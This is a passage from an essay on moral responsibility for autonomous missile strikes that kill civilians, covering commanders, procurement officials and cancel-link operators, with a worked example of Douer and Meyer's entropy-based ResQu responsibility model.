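The missile does badly on the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The commander wants to destroy the carrier and spare civilians. The missile responds to the first reason within limits, because it can follow the carrier a short distance. But it flies on if a bus arrives or the carrier's crew surrender. The condition applies to the people and equipment together, so the seeker itself need not recognise a bus. A link to the missile and an attentive drone operator would be enough to make the whole system respond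 to one.

The attack comes closer to meeting the tracing condition, because the commander knew how the missile worked, that nobody could stop it, and that he would have to account for the result. The conditions can therefore lead to different conclusions, and a person may be responsible for an attack that was out of his control by the time it went wrong.

The usual illustration is a drunk driver. By the time he hits a cyclist he may be unable to steer properly, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. In the same way, the commander is responsible because he had full control until launch, knew that launching would end it, knew what kinds of things might then go wrong, and could have waited. The comparison is imperfect, since drunk driving is wrong from the start and firing a missile at a military vehicle may be entirely proper, but in both cases a person who knowingly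 gives up control is still responsible for what follows.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) adapts a related idea from medicine, the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. She proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that act too fast or too slowly for a person to supervise. They would work through the likely situations in simulations, with time to think, and record what the system may do and who is accountable for it. A simple directive for the missile might forbid launching until a drone has searched every road into the junction.

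*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes control before a moral problem arises from control while it is happening. People who decide early have more time to deliberate but know less about the situation that will actually occur. The paper recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance while keeping the ability to adjust the plan at the last minute. The crew of a missile without a data link cannot make such adjustments after launch.

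### A change nobody could foresee

The tracing argument is persuasive when the weapon hits a bus on a bus route. Suppose instead that the crew searched every road, found no traffic and fired. With 20 seconds left, a civilian rescue helicopter that nobody had reported in the area lands beside the carrier, and the seeker homes in on the helicopter's warm engine.

A strict reading of the argument is too broad. It makes the commander responsible because he knew he could not respond to anything that happened after launch, but the same reasoning would make every archer and gunner in history responsible for every accident after the shot. One of Devitt's conditions for moral responsibility is that the person could reasonably foresee the consequences of a decision, and the commander could not have foreseen the helicopter. In her earlier chapter, she considers a child who walks into a building after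 someone has fired at it. For most of the history of warfare, she writes, people have seen such a death as "a terrible but not immoral consequence" of the shot.

The commander could not foresee the helicopter, but he could foresee that something unexpected might happen, and a cancel option is useful mainly for unexpected events. If he had a missile with a link on the same launcher and left it there for no good reason, he is responsible for giving up that protection, though he deserves less blame than someone who ignored a bus timetable. If he had no such missile, he did what he could and is not to blame for the deaths.

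The officials who bought the missile are in a different position from the commander. Suppose that an unforeseeable event of this kind happens in one launch out of every 1,000. No commander can predict it for his own launch, but an official who buys 5,000 missiles should expect about five such cases if the army fires them all. Whether the officials were wrong to accept that risk depends on what a link would have cost and what else the army needed. They should have considered this before buying, and they can be held responsible if they did not.

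Responsibility is spread in this way in most attacks. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind an attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the execution of the attack. Ethicists call the result the "problem of many hands". Each person's share of responsibility may be real but too small to punish, which is one more reason to make the state answerable for the whole attack.

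### Blaming the operator

A cancel option adds another person for an inquiry to blame. Suppose the army fits a link to the missile and gives an operator the job of cancelling attacks. The camera's view is so narrow that the bus appears on her screen only four seconds before impact, and she needs five seconds to recognise it, decide and turn the missile away. According to the log, the link was working and she sent no command. An inquiry could easily conclude that she failed, although the narrow camera view and the loose target profile left her no chance.

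The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control back to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver was never really in control, because the design provided neither the time nor the information to intervene.

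An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a Navy F/A-18. His position was partly similar, but a better-worded order might have prevented the launch, so he was not simply a scapegoat.

Operators need the authority to cancel an attack as much as they need the time. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe operators who have a duty but lack the power to carry it out. An operator who must cancel mistaken attacks but needs a commander's permission is in this position. If the commander is busy or out of contact, the operator cannot cancel the attack but will still be named in the log.

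This does not excuse every operator. One who saw the bus 40 seconds before impact and had the authority to turn the missile away had ample time to do it. Nor is it a reason to leave out the link. Leaving it out would protect the operator from unfair blame but would not make the passengers any safer.

### Measuring how much a person contributed

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, wanted to measure how much difference a person makes in a system that is partly automatic. Their ResQu model (the name stands for "responsibility quantification") uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain an outcome is. The entropy of a set of possible outcomes with probabilities *p* is

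H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The model asks how much uncertainty about the final action remains once one knows what the machine concluded. Whatever remains must come from the person. If *Y* is the machine's classification and *X* is the final action, the human share is

(H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two together.

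In this invented example, a weapon with a link to its operator detects 100 objects. Its seeker accepts 50 as targets and rejects the rest. The operator cannot order an attack on a rejected object, but she cancels five of the 50 attacks on accepted ones.

| | Attack goes ahead | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeker accepts the object** | 45 | 5 |
| **Seeker rejects the object** | 0 | 50 |

The seeker's classification is like a coin toss, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The attack goes ahead in 45 cases out of 100, which gives H(X) = 0.993 bits. The combined entropy of the three possible cases, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50, is 1.234 bits. The operator's share is therefore

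(1.234 − 1) / 0.993 = 0.24

or about 24%. If she never cancelled anything, or the weapon had no link, her share would be zero, because the seeker's classification would settle every outcome.

In Douer and Meyer's own calculations, the operator can also attack objects that the machine has rejected. The human share fell below 20% when the machine scored more than twice as high as the operator on a standard statistical measure of the ability to tell targets from other objects. When the machine scored more than three times as high, the share was close to zero, because a sensible operator mostly does what such a machine suggests. They conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence.

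The result helps designers decide whether a supervisor's job is worth having, but it is a poor guide to blame. The 24% is an average over many attacks, so it does not show what the operator should have done about a particular bus. The formula would also give 24% to an operator who cancelled five attacks at random. Douer and Meyer avoid that problem by assuming an operator who makes the best use of the evidence, but real operators do not always do so. The model also ignores time, so it can treat approving an attack and failing to veto it as equivalent. It starts when the seeker classifies an object, so it leaves out the commander's decisions about where and when to fire, which are the only human decisions for a missile without a link.

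Douer and Meyer also describe a simpler model for judging a single past event, in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to decide the result. If the operator could have saved the bus by herself, N is 0 and her responsibility is 1. If she also needed permission that the commander was refusing, N is 1 and her responsibility is one half. This is closer to how people assign blame, but it still doesn't show whether her picture was good enough to act on.

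### What the seeker changes

An ordinary artillery shell cannot be recalled after firing either. If the crew had fired one at the carrier and killed the passengers on the passing bus, most of the legal analysis would be the same. The commander's guilt would depend on what he knew about the risk, his superiors would answer only for crimes by their subordinates, and the state would be responsible if he had failed to take a feasible precaution.

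The gunner chose where the shell would land, while the seeker selected the bus, but this difference does not relieve the commander of responsibility. Van Diggelen and colleagues, like Scharre and Horowitz, distinguish a guided torpedo, which carries out a decision that people made at launch, from a naval mine that explodes when it detects a ship's sound, but they see no clear boundary between the two. The missile is close to the torpedo as long as the carrier stays where the commander saw it. If the carrier has driven off, the missile is more like the mine, since it will strike whatever fits the description. Even then, the seeker has no intentions that could replace the commander's.

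The seeker does change who has the knowledge on which responsibility depends. Gunners have tables that show how widely their shells scatter at each range, and the scatter is much the same whatever the traffic. A seeker's mistakes depend on the traffic, the weather and the threshold that engineers set, so the commander has to rely on tests that other people designed.

Those tests may not measure how often the seeker locks on to civilian vehicles; the SADARM tests did not. Firing the weapon at a road full of traffic without that figure is like shelling a town without range tables. If his army never measured it, the commander should treat the risk as unknown and keep the weapon away from traffic. If he fires it there anyway, the people who sent it to him without that figure share the blame.
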